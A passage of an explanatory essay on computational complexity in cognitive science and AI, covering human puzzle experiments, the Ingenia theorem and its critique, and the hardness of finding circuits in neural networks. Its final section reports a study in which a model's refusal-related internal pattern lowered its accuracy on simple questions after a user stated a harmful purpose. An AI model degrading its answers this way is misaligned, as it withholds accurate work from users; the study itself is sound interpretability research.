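These results are good evidence that part of the difficulty comes from the puzzle and doesn't depend on who or what is solving it. They are much weaker evidence that people are sensitive to NP-hardness. Six items have only 64 possible selections and five propositions only 32 combinations of truth values, which a patient person could check by hand. Each task also used puzzles of a single size, so the data don't show how difficulty grows with size. Closeness to a threshold makes easy problems harder too. A shopper can see at a glance that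 a basket costs less than £50 if the total is £20, but has to add up the prices if it is £49.80, even though addition is tractable. Franco and colleagues note that their measures also apply to problems in P.

### Sentences, categories and other minds

The logician Jakub Szymanik has looked for effects of computational complexity in more everyday abilities. *Tractability and the computational mind* (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2019) reviews evidence on how people understand sentences, learn categories and reason about other people. It describes several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails but the fixed-parameter version survives.

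The work on sentences began with words such as "all" and "most". To check that all the cars in a car park are blue, a person can look at each car once without keeping count. For "an even number of the cars are blue", the person only has to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. For "more than half", the person has to keep a tally that can grow without limit. In an experiment that Szymanik and Marcin Zajenkowski published in 2010, people took longest to check "more than half" sentences and were quickest with "all" and "some". This result supports the analysis of memory demands, but it is not evidence for or against either version of the thesis, because all these sentences can be checked in polynomial time.

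On its strongest reading, "Most of the dots are connected to each other" means that more than half of the dots form a group in which every pair is directly connected. Checking this is a clique problem and NP-hard, so on the P-Cognition thesis people shouldn't be able to do it in general. Fabian Schlotterbeck and Oliver Bott reported in 2013 that people who completed pictures to match such sentences seemed to understand the intractable readings. But when they had to check finished pictures, the task quickly became too hard for them unless a simple shortcut worked.

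A small parameter can explain this mixture of success and failure. Checking whether "All but two of the dots are connected to each other" is true is the dinner problem with unconnected pairs as the quarrels, so it is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of exceptions. The argument assumes that understanding a sentence involves being able to check whether it is true, which not all philosophers of language accept.

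Jacob Feldman proposed in 2000 that people find a category harder to learn the longer its shortest description is. "Large blue stamps and small blue stamps" reduces to "blue stamps", but "large blue stamps and small red stamps" can't be shortened like this. Finding the shortest description is NP-hard in general, so the P-Cognition thesis would exclude a model in which learners always find it. The fixed-parameter version allows the model if objects have few features. Three yes-or-no features allow 256 categories, four allow 65,536, and six allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The model is therefore plausible for the simple shapes that psychologists use, but much less so for learning what a dog is, unless learners can first narrow down the relevant features.

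In reasoning about other minds, however, Szymanik and Verbrugge report a case in which the tasks that people find harder are not the ones with higher computational complexity. A 2018 proof by Iris van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik illustrates how difficulty and complexity can differ. People struggle with nested beliefs, such as "Ann thinks that Ben thinks that Cleo knows", but in their model, working out what everyone believes after a series of events is intractable even with few layers of nesting. A limit on nesting therefore can't explain how people manage the task, and their trouble with extra layers may come from something else, such as limited memory.

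### People and language models on the same puzzles

Researchers can also compare people with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using the length of the reasoning as a measure of effort. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a study of seven reasoning tasks in which this length correlated with people's response times, with coefficients between 0.34 and 0.89.

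Some of that agreement may reflect the length of the questions. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of choosing between explanations, question length alone correlated with human response times at 0.67. After controlling for length, the study still found a clear relationship between human response times and the effort of the model GPT-OSS-120B. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that giving two models from the same family more room to reason didn't make their effort track human effort any more closely.

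The most informative comparison is *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026), which tested 521 people and three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main set had 100 small puzzles of five kinds, including arithmetic, mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Within each kind, people and models largely agreed on which puzzles were harder, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When the researchers pooled all the puzzles, the correlations became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

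The reversal arose because people took longest on arithmetic, where the models wrote least, and solved mazes faster than average, though the models wrote most about them. Mazes were hardest for the models even though finding the shortest path through a maze is tractable, while working out where the mines must be in Minesweeper is intractable for boards of unlimited size. Formal hardness describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it needn't predict which kind of small puzzle takes a particular solver the most effort.

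### From puzzles to perception

All these experiments use tasks that people work on deliberately. Participants in the 2016 knapsack study spent almost three minutes on an average attempt. A listener, by contrast, divides speech into words without noticing, so success or failure at these puzzles is poor evidence about what perception computes.

People may use both perception and reasoning to draw tours. Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues (2008) suggest in *Individual Differences in Optimization Problem Solving* that people solve small puzzles mostly by eye and reason more as the number of cities grows. They cite a study by van Rooij and others in which adults, 12-year-olds and 7-year-olds solved puzzles with 5, 10 and 15 cities. The children's results suggested that perception alone can produce good tours, while the adults also used reasoning to improve on what they saw. In another study,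 101 people solved puzzles with 30 to 90 cities, and their performance correlated more strongly with verbal reasoning than with visuospatial ability.

Chronicle and colleagues argued that if larger puzzles require more reasoning, people should differ more consistently in how well they do on them. Among 112 students, the average correlation between a person's results on different puzzles was 0.22 for 30-city puzzles and 0.26 for 40-city puzzles. This difference is too small to settle whether larger puzzles require more reasoning.

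An experiment on perception itself would need a task that people can do at a glance, with a time limit too short for reasoning. To test the fixed-parameter account, researchers would also have to vary the suspected parameter independently of display size, as in the tests proposed for the dinner and analogy models.

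## Training human-level AI from examples of human behaviour

The language models in those puzzle experiments learned mostly from text that people wrote. Many AI developers believe that with enough examples of human behaviour, machine learning will produce a system that can do whatever people can. Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and cognitive science, was similarly optimistic in 1957, when he announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

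van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, challenge this belief with a proof. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities is possible in principle. They argue that finding one by learning from examples is intractable.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If the task is intractable even under these ideal conditions, it is also intractable for real engineers.

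Van Rooij and colleagues call the formal version of the task AI-by-Learning. The table explains the task's symbols with an invented example in which a program has to choose replies to short messages.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | A situation, described in n bits | A message of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters |
| B | All possible behaviours | 1,024 stock replies |
| Bₛ | The behaviours a person might show in situation s | The 8 replies that suit the message |
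| D | The distribution of situations and the behaviours people show in them | How often people receive each message and send each reply |
| A | The algorithm that Dr Ingenia has to find | A program that picks a reply |
| K | The maximum length of the program | One gigabyte |
| ε(n) | The required margin over chance | 1/n², or one in a million |
| δ(n) | The required probability that learning succeeds | 1/n, or one training run in a thousand |

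Dr Ingenia receives K and can draw samples from D, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. The task is to find a program no longer than K which, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the chance level, the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. In the example, random picking produces 7,812.5 suitable replies per million messages. Dr Ingenia's program has to produce only 7,813.5, and the learning method is allowed to fail in 999 out of a thousand training runs.

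The standard can be even lower, because ε and δ both only have to be "non-negligible", meaning that for some constant d they stay at or above 1/nᵈ once n is large. A margin of 1/n¹⁰⁰ is therefore acceptable, but 1/2ⁿ isn't.

The program can be a neural network or any other algorithm, as long as it comes from a class rich enough to include feedforward networks, logical circuits or something equivalent to finite-state machines. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow a class in which every program runs in polynomial time, in which case the difficulty must come from finding the program rather than running it.

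### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver draws strings of n bits from some distribution, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows a size limit k. Exactly one of two cases holds:

- Perfect: some fast program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
- Chance: no program of length at most k, however slow, predicts labels noticeably better than a coin toss. Its success rate is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

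The solver has to decide which case holds, and the two are extremely far apart. If n is 10,000 and c is one half, the best program in the chance case beats a coin toss by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could then use it as follows:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour, and set K equal to k. With two possible behaviours, chance level is 50%.
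2. Run the learning method to obtain a program.
3. Test the program on fresh strings.
4. Repeat this many times. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

For example, suppose the method succeeds in one run out of ten, and a successful program is right at least 50.01% of the time. In the perfect case, 44 runs give a 99% probability of at least one success. Two billion test strings per program are enough to tell 50.01% from 50% reliably. In the chance case, no program within the size limit can pass the test except by luck. The numbers of runs and tests grow only polynomially with n, so the procedure is fast.

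A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so is AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

### Where the hardness comes from

The proof that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which answered a question the computer scientist Ker-I Ko raised in 1991. The proof uses a randomised reduction, so a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would let randomised algorithms solve every problem in NP efficiently. The Ingenia theorem therefore assumes that randomised algorithms can't do this, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

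The hard cases are peculiar. In the perfect case, the labels follow a parity rule, which selects some of the bits and gives the label 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| String | Label |
|---|---|
| 110 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 |

The rules "copy the first bit" and "give 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1" both fit all three strings. With strings of a thousand bits and 600 independent examples, 2⁴⁰⁰ parity rules fit. A computer can easily find one of them by treating the examples as simultaneous equations and solving them by Gaussian elimination. Hirahara points out that the hard part is deciding whether a short program can express a rule that fits.

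The size limit K is therefore essential to the proof. A program slightly longer than the string can store any parity rule, using one bit for each bit of the string to mark whether the rule includes it. After 100,000 examples of a thousand bits each, a rule found by elimination predicts at least 99% of new labels on average. Hirahara's cases are hard only when the limit is too low for a program to store such a rule. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr Ingenia can buy more memory, and in these cases the problem would become easy with slightly more memory than the length of one situation. Real language models are far larger than any text they read at once.

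More memory doesn't make learning easy in general, though. Since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on the theory of learning, theorists have known that some functions are fast to compute but infeasible to learn, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. With a good cipher, for example, an observer who sees many messages and their encrypted versions, but not the key, can't work out how the next message will be encrypted. The evidence for this hardness comes from cryptography, and Hirahara describes proving a corresponding NP-hardness result as an outstanding open question.

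The obstacle in the proof is computing time, not a shortage of data. Suppose a perfect program of at most 1,000 bits exists. Any program within that limit that fits 70,000 random examples will almost certainly be right at least 99% of the time on new ones. An exhaustive search would find such a program, but might have to check 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates. Van Rooij and colleagues warn that scaling up would take astronomical amounts of time and numbers of samples. Their theorem supports only the warning about time. It rules out polynomial growth in computing time, but doesn't establish how large n must be before learning becomes infeasible.

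### The conclusion about decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like but doesn't approximate human behaviour. They expect its errors to be large and to occur in exponentially many situations. If a test suggests otherwise, they infer that the test wasn't rigorous enough.

They apply this conclusion to language, reasoning and perception separately, because each alone covers an unlimited range of situations. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could make the pieces quickly and join them quickly, they could make the whole quickly, which contradicts the theorem.

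Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly concerned about psychology, where some researchers treat AI systems as models of the mind or use them in place of human participants. They trace this to "makeism", the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. They would rather use computation as a tool for developing theories, as in the complexity analyses of segmentation and analogy.

In 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. In Radboud University's announcement of the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". This is stronger than the 2024 claim, which was about the short run.

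In the same announcement, Guest also argues that a system can predict what people will say without explaining why they say it, just as people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone understood what causes them. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem, and would hold even for an AI system that predicted people perfectly.

### Two meanings of one symbol

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disputes the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of how people behave, but their proof lets D be any distribution, because the solver feeds the learning method strings and labels from Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those strings, and then the reduction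 wouldn't work.

Human behaviour has structure that lets a learner exclude most conceivable distributions before seeing any data. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes they respond to have a regular visual structure. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if D means any distribution, but it then concerns the general problem of learning a function from examples, and Valiant's work had already established that some functions can't be learned.

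Guerzhoy supports the objection by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof does not depend on the data being about human behaviour, so if it were valid, it would also prove that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to classify them successfully in 2012.

The low standard in AI-by-Learning leads to the same conclusion without a neural network. In the example with messages, 8 of the 1,024 replies suit each message, so the average reply suits 0.78% of messages, which equals the chance level. Unless every reply suits the same number of messages, at least one does better than chance. For example, "OK, thanks" might suit 5% of messages. A program that always sends this reply would beat chance by far more than one in a million, and Dr Ingenia can find that reply by counting which one occurs most often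 in the data.

People do some things much more often than others, so a program that always does the same thing can pass the theorem's test. If such a program passes, van Rooij and colleagues can't be right that existing AI systems fail to meet even this low standard. The same approach fails in the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance because the two labels are almost equally common.

### Inductive bias

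According to Guerzhoy, a correct proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs such assumptions. Suppose three switches control a lamp in an unknown way, and a learner has seen what happens in six of the eight possible settings. Four rules fit these observations, one for each way the lamp could behave in the other two settings. If all four are equally likely, any prediction about an unseen setting is right half the time.

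The No Free Lunch theorems extend this to learning in general. Averaged over all possible patterns, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. A method does well only if its assumptions suit the patterns it is applied to.

For example, the design of convolutional networks, which engineers use to recognise images, assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The network therefore applies the same small detector at every position in the image. A layer that produces one output for each pixel of a 100-by-100 image would need 100 million adjustable numbers if every output had its own connection to every pixel, but it needs only nine if it uses a shared three-by-three-pixel detector.

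Rearranging the pixels of every photograph in the same random way would preserve the information in the photographs. But a convolutional network would lose its advantage, because neighbouring pixels would no longer show neighbouring parts of the scene. So the difficulty of learning depends on how well the learner's assumptions match the data. An analysis of arbitrary distributions leaves this out.

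Nobody has identified an inductive bias that does the same for human behaviour as a whole, and Guerzhoy grants that nobody ever will. Children give some evidence that one exists. They start with whatever assumptions evolution has given them, and within about twenty years they behave like adults. They also learn by acting and asking questions, not only by watching, but van Rooij and colleagues let Dr Ingenia use any means, which would include these.

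### Could a better definition repair the proof?

Guerzhoy argues that nobody can prove anything mathematical about learning human behaviour without defining that behaviour precisely. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes more generally that "general intelligence" has no definite meaning without a specified range of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance and a limit on resources. Even an arbitrarily small change in how often the tasks occur can determine whether a system qualifies. This is equally a problem for unqualified claims that AGI is near and unqualified proofs that it is out of reach.

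But a definition alone wouldn't repair the theorem, because complexity theory classifies problems by how hard they are across infinitely many inputs, and here a single input is a whole distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that an algorithm generates human behaviour, and allow that it may be fast. A "learning method" could ignore its data and print this algorithm. If the memory limit is high enough, this method solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost instantly. Engineers can't use it, because nobody knows what to print, but it exists, so the claim that "no tractable method exists or can exist" is false for this one distribution.

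A repaired theorem would need a family of possible targets, such as all the languages a child might grow up with, and a proof that no fast method learns every member of the family. Since children learn whichever language surrounds them, the choice of family would determine the result.

A defence could draw on the original article, where van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour might then include arbitrary functions after all, and some of those are infeasible to learn.

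Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and adds that learning may become easier if the data include the steps people write down. The task becomes unnatural if the data leave out something essential. Suppose a person encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. Without the key, neither a learner nor another person could predict the result, so a machine that can't predict it doesn't fall short of human level. If the key is part of the situation, the machine only has to learn how to use it, and the same skill works for any key.

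### Evolution and P versus NP

In the workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit involved: no computer could produce human-level language, doing so would take too long, or a model couldn't learn it from a realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy places the Ingenia theorem among the arguments about learning.

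Guerzhoy also questions whether sceptics can take P ≠ NP for granted. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. Guerzhoy argues that if P ≠ NP would make producing such organisms intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. If those are the only options, it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an unlikely event happened.

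An intractable problem can have easy cases, and evolution, considered as a search process, had to succeed in only one world. The human case may have been easy, or small enough to solve with the time and organisms available. The existence of people is therefore no evidence that P = NP. Evolution also solved a different problem from Dr Ingenia's, because it had no examples of human behaviour to copy.

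The argument is more effective against the broader claim that no method could feasibly produce human-level minds. Evolution has produced them, so anyone who makes that claim has to explain why engineers couldn't. The explanation might be that evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, but supporting it would require estimates of the time and resources needed, which a proof of NP-hardness doesn't provide.

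### What the theorem supports

The theorem supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws from it. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, no fast learning method can always find, for every possible distribution, a program within the size limit that beats chance, even when a perfect one exists. Guerzhoy similarly describes the result as a proof that some functions are unlearnable.

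This refutes one argument for the belief that human-level AI will come from more data, namely that machine learning finds any pattern if it has enough examples. A developer has to give reasons for thinking that human behaviour is one of the patterns machine learning can find. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

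The strongest AI systems can now do research that very few people could do. For example, models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) dismiss such progress in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that high scores on standard tests are unreliable because the questions may have appeared in the training data, the tests may be badly designed, and developers may optimise their systems for them. They consider AGI mathematically impossible, but for a different reason from van Rooij and colleagues. They believe no computer model can capture the behaviour of systems as complex as human beings. Their criticism of tests is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a new theorem, whose proof couldn't have been in the training data.

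The Ingenia theorem is about how the work grows over all distributions, so no list of achievements can refute it. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that learning in actual systems may be practical for "trivially simple situations" but that scaling up to situations of human-level complexity would take astronomical resources. The achievements do count against this inference, because mathematical research is not trivially simple.

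AI-by-Learning is about being human-like, which a system doesn't have to be to reach human level at a task. Developers train models by imitation and also by trial and error on problems with answers that a computer can check, so a model's success in mathematics is little evidence of how far imitation alone can go.

The models still differ from people in ways that van Rooij and colleagues would expect. For example, mazes were the hardest puzzles for recent models but not for people. Such differences are evidence that the models don't work through problems as people do, but not evidence of intractability, since a system can differ from people because its developers trained it for something else.

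Researchers could test the claim about growth more directly by choosing a fixed standard of human-likeness, making the situations gradually longer and more complex, and measuring how much additional training a system needs to keep meeting the standard. If the training needed rose exponentially for every kind of system they tried, this would support the pessimistic view of human behaviour. If it rose slowly, human behaviour would probably have a structure that learning methods can exploit, as photographs do.

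## Finding out how a network or a mind works

Some cognitive scientists hope that trained networks will give them a shortcut to theories of the mind. A network that learns to do what people do is easier to study than a brain, because researchers can read every number inside it, change any of them and run it again. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) collects statements of this belief. Grace Lindsay and David Bau, for example, wrote in 2023 that experiments on artificial neural networks (ANNs) are easier than experiments on brains "because ANNs are fully observable and perturbable". Steven Piantadosi holds that if a network succeeds, a theory is "certainly in there".

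Full access to a system doesn't guarantee a fast way to find out how it works. Similarly, someone who can see every friendship on Facebook still has no quick way to find 300 people who are all friends with one another. Federico Adolfi and Todd Wareham had helped to show that segmentation is easier than researchers thought, but with Martina Vilas they found that a basic step in explaining a network is harder than expected.

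### Circuits

One step in explaining how a network works is to find the part responsible for a behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues study multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of most larger ones, including language models. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds up the results and a fixed number called its bias. It passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The last neuron turns its total into an answer of 1 or 0.

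A circuit is a subset of the neurons, together with all the connections between them. Researchers test a circuit by removing the rest of the network. The 2024 paper defines two problems:

- In the local problem, the input is a network, one input to that network and a number u. The question is whether some circuit with at most u neurons gives the same answer as the whole network on that one input.
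- In the global problem, the circuit must give the same answer as the network on every possible input.

A small circuit is attractive because it is a short description of what the network does. Both problems should be easier than explaining the behaviour, because they leave out most of what an explanation needs, such as what each neuron contributes.

### A triangle turned into a network

Both problems are NP-hard. The proof turns any group of people and their friendships into a network whose small circuits correspond to cliques. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are all friends with one another, and Dan is friends only with Cleo. The network used to check whether three of them form a clique has one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, an input neuron and an output neuron, for a total of 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 neurons.

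The input neuron connects to every person, each person to their own friendships, and each friendship to the output neuron. All these connections have a weight of 1. The input is 1.

| Layer | Bias | Results in the whole network | Results without Dan and Cleo–Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People | 0 | 1 for each of four | 1 for each of three |
| Friendships | −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for each of four | 1 for each of three |
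| Output | −2 | 4 − 2 = 2, so the answer is 1 | 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is 1 |

A friendship neuron is active only if the circuit contains both friends, and the output neuron is active only if at least three friendship neurons are. The smallest circuit therefore has eight neurons: the input, the output, three for the people in the triangle and three for their friendships.

If the four people were friends in a square instead (Ann with Ben, Ben with Cleo, Cleo with Dan, Dan with Ann), the network would again have ten neurons. But any three sides of a square touch all four corners, so the smallest circuit would have nine neurons. The network therefore has a circuit of eight neurons exactly when the group contains a triangle.

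For a clique of k people, the circuit has k(k − 1)/2 neurons for friendships, k for people and two others. A group of 300 mutual friends therefore corresponds to a circuit of 45,152 neurons, and a fast method for finding circuits would also find the friends quickly. The same network also works for the global problem if its input can only be 0 or 1, because the network and all its circuits output 0 when the input is 0.

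### Features that don't help

As with analogy, the next question is whether the problem becomes tractable when some feature of the network or circuit is small. Most of the answers follow from the network of friends.

| Feature | In the triangle example | For a clique of k people | Enough if small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the network | 4 | 4 | No |
| Input neurons | 1 | 1 | No |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 | No |
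| Largest weight | 1 | 1 | No |
| Largest bias, ignoring the sign | 2 | k(k − 1)/2 − 1 | No |
| Neurons in the circuit | 8 | k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 | No |
| Neurons in the circuit's widest layer | 3 | k(k − 1)/2 | No |
| Neurons in the whole network | 10 | Grows with the number of people and friendships | Yes, but trivially |

Keeping the first seven small together doesn't help either, because in the construction each of them is constant or depends only on k, and clique is W[1]-hard for k. The 2024 paper also lists the width of the network's widest layer among the features that don't help, but that width grows with the number of friendships, so the proof doesn't support including it. The later version of the results lists the number of layers instead.

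The result for circuit size matters most in practice, because researchers hope that networks carry out each task with a small circuit. Even a small circuit can be hard to find. A network with a million neurons, for example, contains about 2.5 × 10⁴³ groups of eight neurons.

### Nearly smallest circuits

Researchers seldom need the smallest circuit, so Adolfi and colleagues also considered approximation. One standard would be to find a circuit with at most d more neurons than the smallest, where d is fixed. To rule out an efficient method for doing this, they join d + 1 copies of a network into a larger one. If the method's circuit for the larger network has at most d extra neurons, at least one copy has no extra neurons, so the method has found the smallest circuit for that copy.

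They also rule out a method that can come within any chosen percentage, such as 10% or 1%, of the smallest size. This leaves open a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary. The proof starts from the dinner problem, which has such a guarantee. A host who picks any two remaining guests who have quarrelled, leaves out both, and repeats this until no quarrels remain will leave out at most twice as many people as necessary. The conclusion that circuits are infeasible to find "even approximately" therefore depends on how close the approximation has to be.

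A stronger result applies to abstract models of biological circuits. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) considers the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour when all others are switched off. It is PSPACE-hard even to find a set whose size is within a factor of the minimum that is proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes every problem in NP. The proof doesn't automatically carry over to layered artificial networks.

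### Easier questions about circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) is a larger study of which questions about circuits are hard. It analyses the following questions, among others.

| Question | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which small set of neurons reproduces the answer alone? | NP-complete | Complete for a class believed to be harder than NP |
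| Which small set changes the answer when removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which small set brings about the answer when it keeps its activity and the other neurons take theirs from different inputs? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which small set has a neuron in every circuit that reproduces the answer? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the answer survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set? | Hard, but fixed-parameter tractable for the size of the set | Fixed-parameter tractable if there are also few input neurons |
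| Which neurons respond strongly to one group of inputs and not to another? | Tractable | Open |
| Which circuit reproduces the answer and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without? | Tractable | Open |

The two columns differ because a proposed circuit is easy to check on one input, but checking it on all inputs can require going through exponentially many of them. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a researcher's test data and then fails on other inputs.

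The circuit in the last row is called quasi-minimal, and a short search finds one. In the triangle example, the search lists the eight people and friendships in any order, such as Dan, Ann, Ben, Cleo and then the friendships. The network works with nothing removed and fails with all eight removed. Removing the first four breaks it, and so does removing the first two, but removing only Dan doesn't. The nine neurons left without Dan are therefore a working circuit that fails if Ann is also removed. This search took three tests. Each test halves the remaining range, so a network with a million neurons needs about 20.

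The circuit still contains the useless neuron for the friendship between Cleo and Dan. In a larger network, most of a quasi-minimal circuit could be useless. The indispensable neuron is indispensable only to the circuit, since other neurons in the full network might perform the same function.

Many researchers look for circuits by removing one component at a time and leaving it out if the behaviour barely changes. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this method in 2023. The method runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues don't expect it to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains both why it gives interesting results and why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

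Adolfi and colleagues recommend choosing a question that is tractable and still good enough for the purpose. A researcher who wants a place to intervene, for example, may need to find only one indispensable neuron. Researchers can translate the NP-complete questions in the middle column into logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest looking for further parameters and for structure in real networks that a method could exploit.

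### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow some of this advice. They distinguish four standards of minimality and illustrate them with a network that has six components and receives two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1. Component 1 outputs y, components 2 and 3 output x, components 4 and 5 output 1 if x and y differ, and component 6 always outputs 0. The network's answer is 1 if an odd number of components output 1, so the answer always equals y.

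| Standard | Components in the circuit | What is guaranteed | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing component 1 breaks the circuit | The other four are unnecessary |
| Locally minimal | 1, 2, 3 | Removing any single component breaks it | Removing 2 and 3 together doesn't |
| Subset-minimal | 2, 4 | Removing any group of components breaks it | Component 1 alone would do |
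| Smallest | 1 | No smaller circuit works | Nothing, by this measure |

Repeatedly trying to remove single components until no more can be removed produces a locally minimal circuit. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of components, so finding these circuits is also tractable when each test is a single run of the network. Locally minimal circuits are a clear improvement on quasi-minimal ones.

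If adding components never breaks a working circuit, one pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. The network of friends has this property because none of its connections has a negative weight. But a method that starts by removing the friendship between Ann and Ben stops at nine neurons. It has to keep Dan, because only three friendships are left and one of them is his. The smallest circuit has eight neurons, and the method can't reach it without putting back a neuron it removed.

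To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues start from groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each group. In the triangle example, removing any one of Ann, Ben, Cleo, the input or the output breaks the network, so the circuit needs all five. Removing any two friendships breaks it, so at most one friendship can go. Removing Dan and a friendship from the triangle also breaks it, so a circuit without Dan needs the whole triangle. The smallest set that meets all these conditions has eight neurons, and it is the smallest circuit.

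Finding such a set is itself NP-hard in general, though modern solvers are often fast. If the method considers only some of the groups, it may propose a set that doesn't work, but no working circuit can be smaller than that set. In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues considered groups of up to three components, and some of the circuits they had found by removing components one at a time were the smallest possible.

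They also replaced tests on sample inputs with proofs. A verification program checks that a circuit stays close to the network for every image in a neighbourhood, which is the set of images that differ slightly from a given one. A circuit counts as robust if it stays close throughout the neighbourhood. The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof, on networks that classify photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB), or that process runway images (TaxiNet). The circuits consist of neurons in the digit network and filters (small pattern detectors) in the others.

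| Images | Time by sampling | Parts | Robust circuits | Time by proof | Parts | Robust circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 seconds | 16.5 | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 19.2 | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.31 seconds | 12.6 | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 15.8 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 seconds | 28.9 | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 seconds | 5.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 6.8 | 100% |

The robust circuits are only slightly larger, so the main drawback is the time it takes to find them. Most circuits found by sampling failed on inputs very close to images on which they had been correct, which supports the explanation of interpretability illusions. However, the networks were small, and Hadad and colleagues say that verification programs can't yet handle the most advanced models.

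### What researchers find in trained networks

Researchers who study large language models mostly rely on heuristics without such guarantees, but they have explained some behaviours well enough to change them. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the user first announced a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the errors to a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that pattern raised accuracy to 93%.

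This is good evidence that the researchers found an important cause. It doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, because they didn't have to show that the mechanism was the smallest possible or that it operates on every input. An experiment like this is also easy to run once researchers have a candidate mechanism. The proofs are about the search for candidates, which a heuristic can do successfully on many networks.

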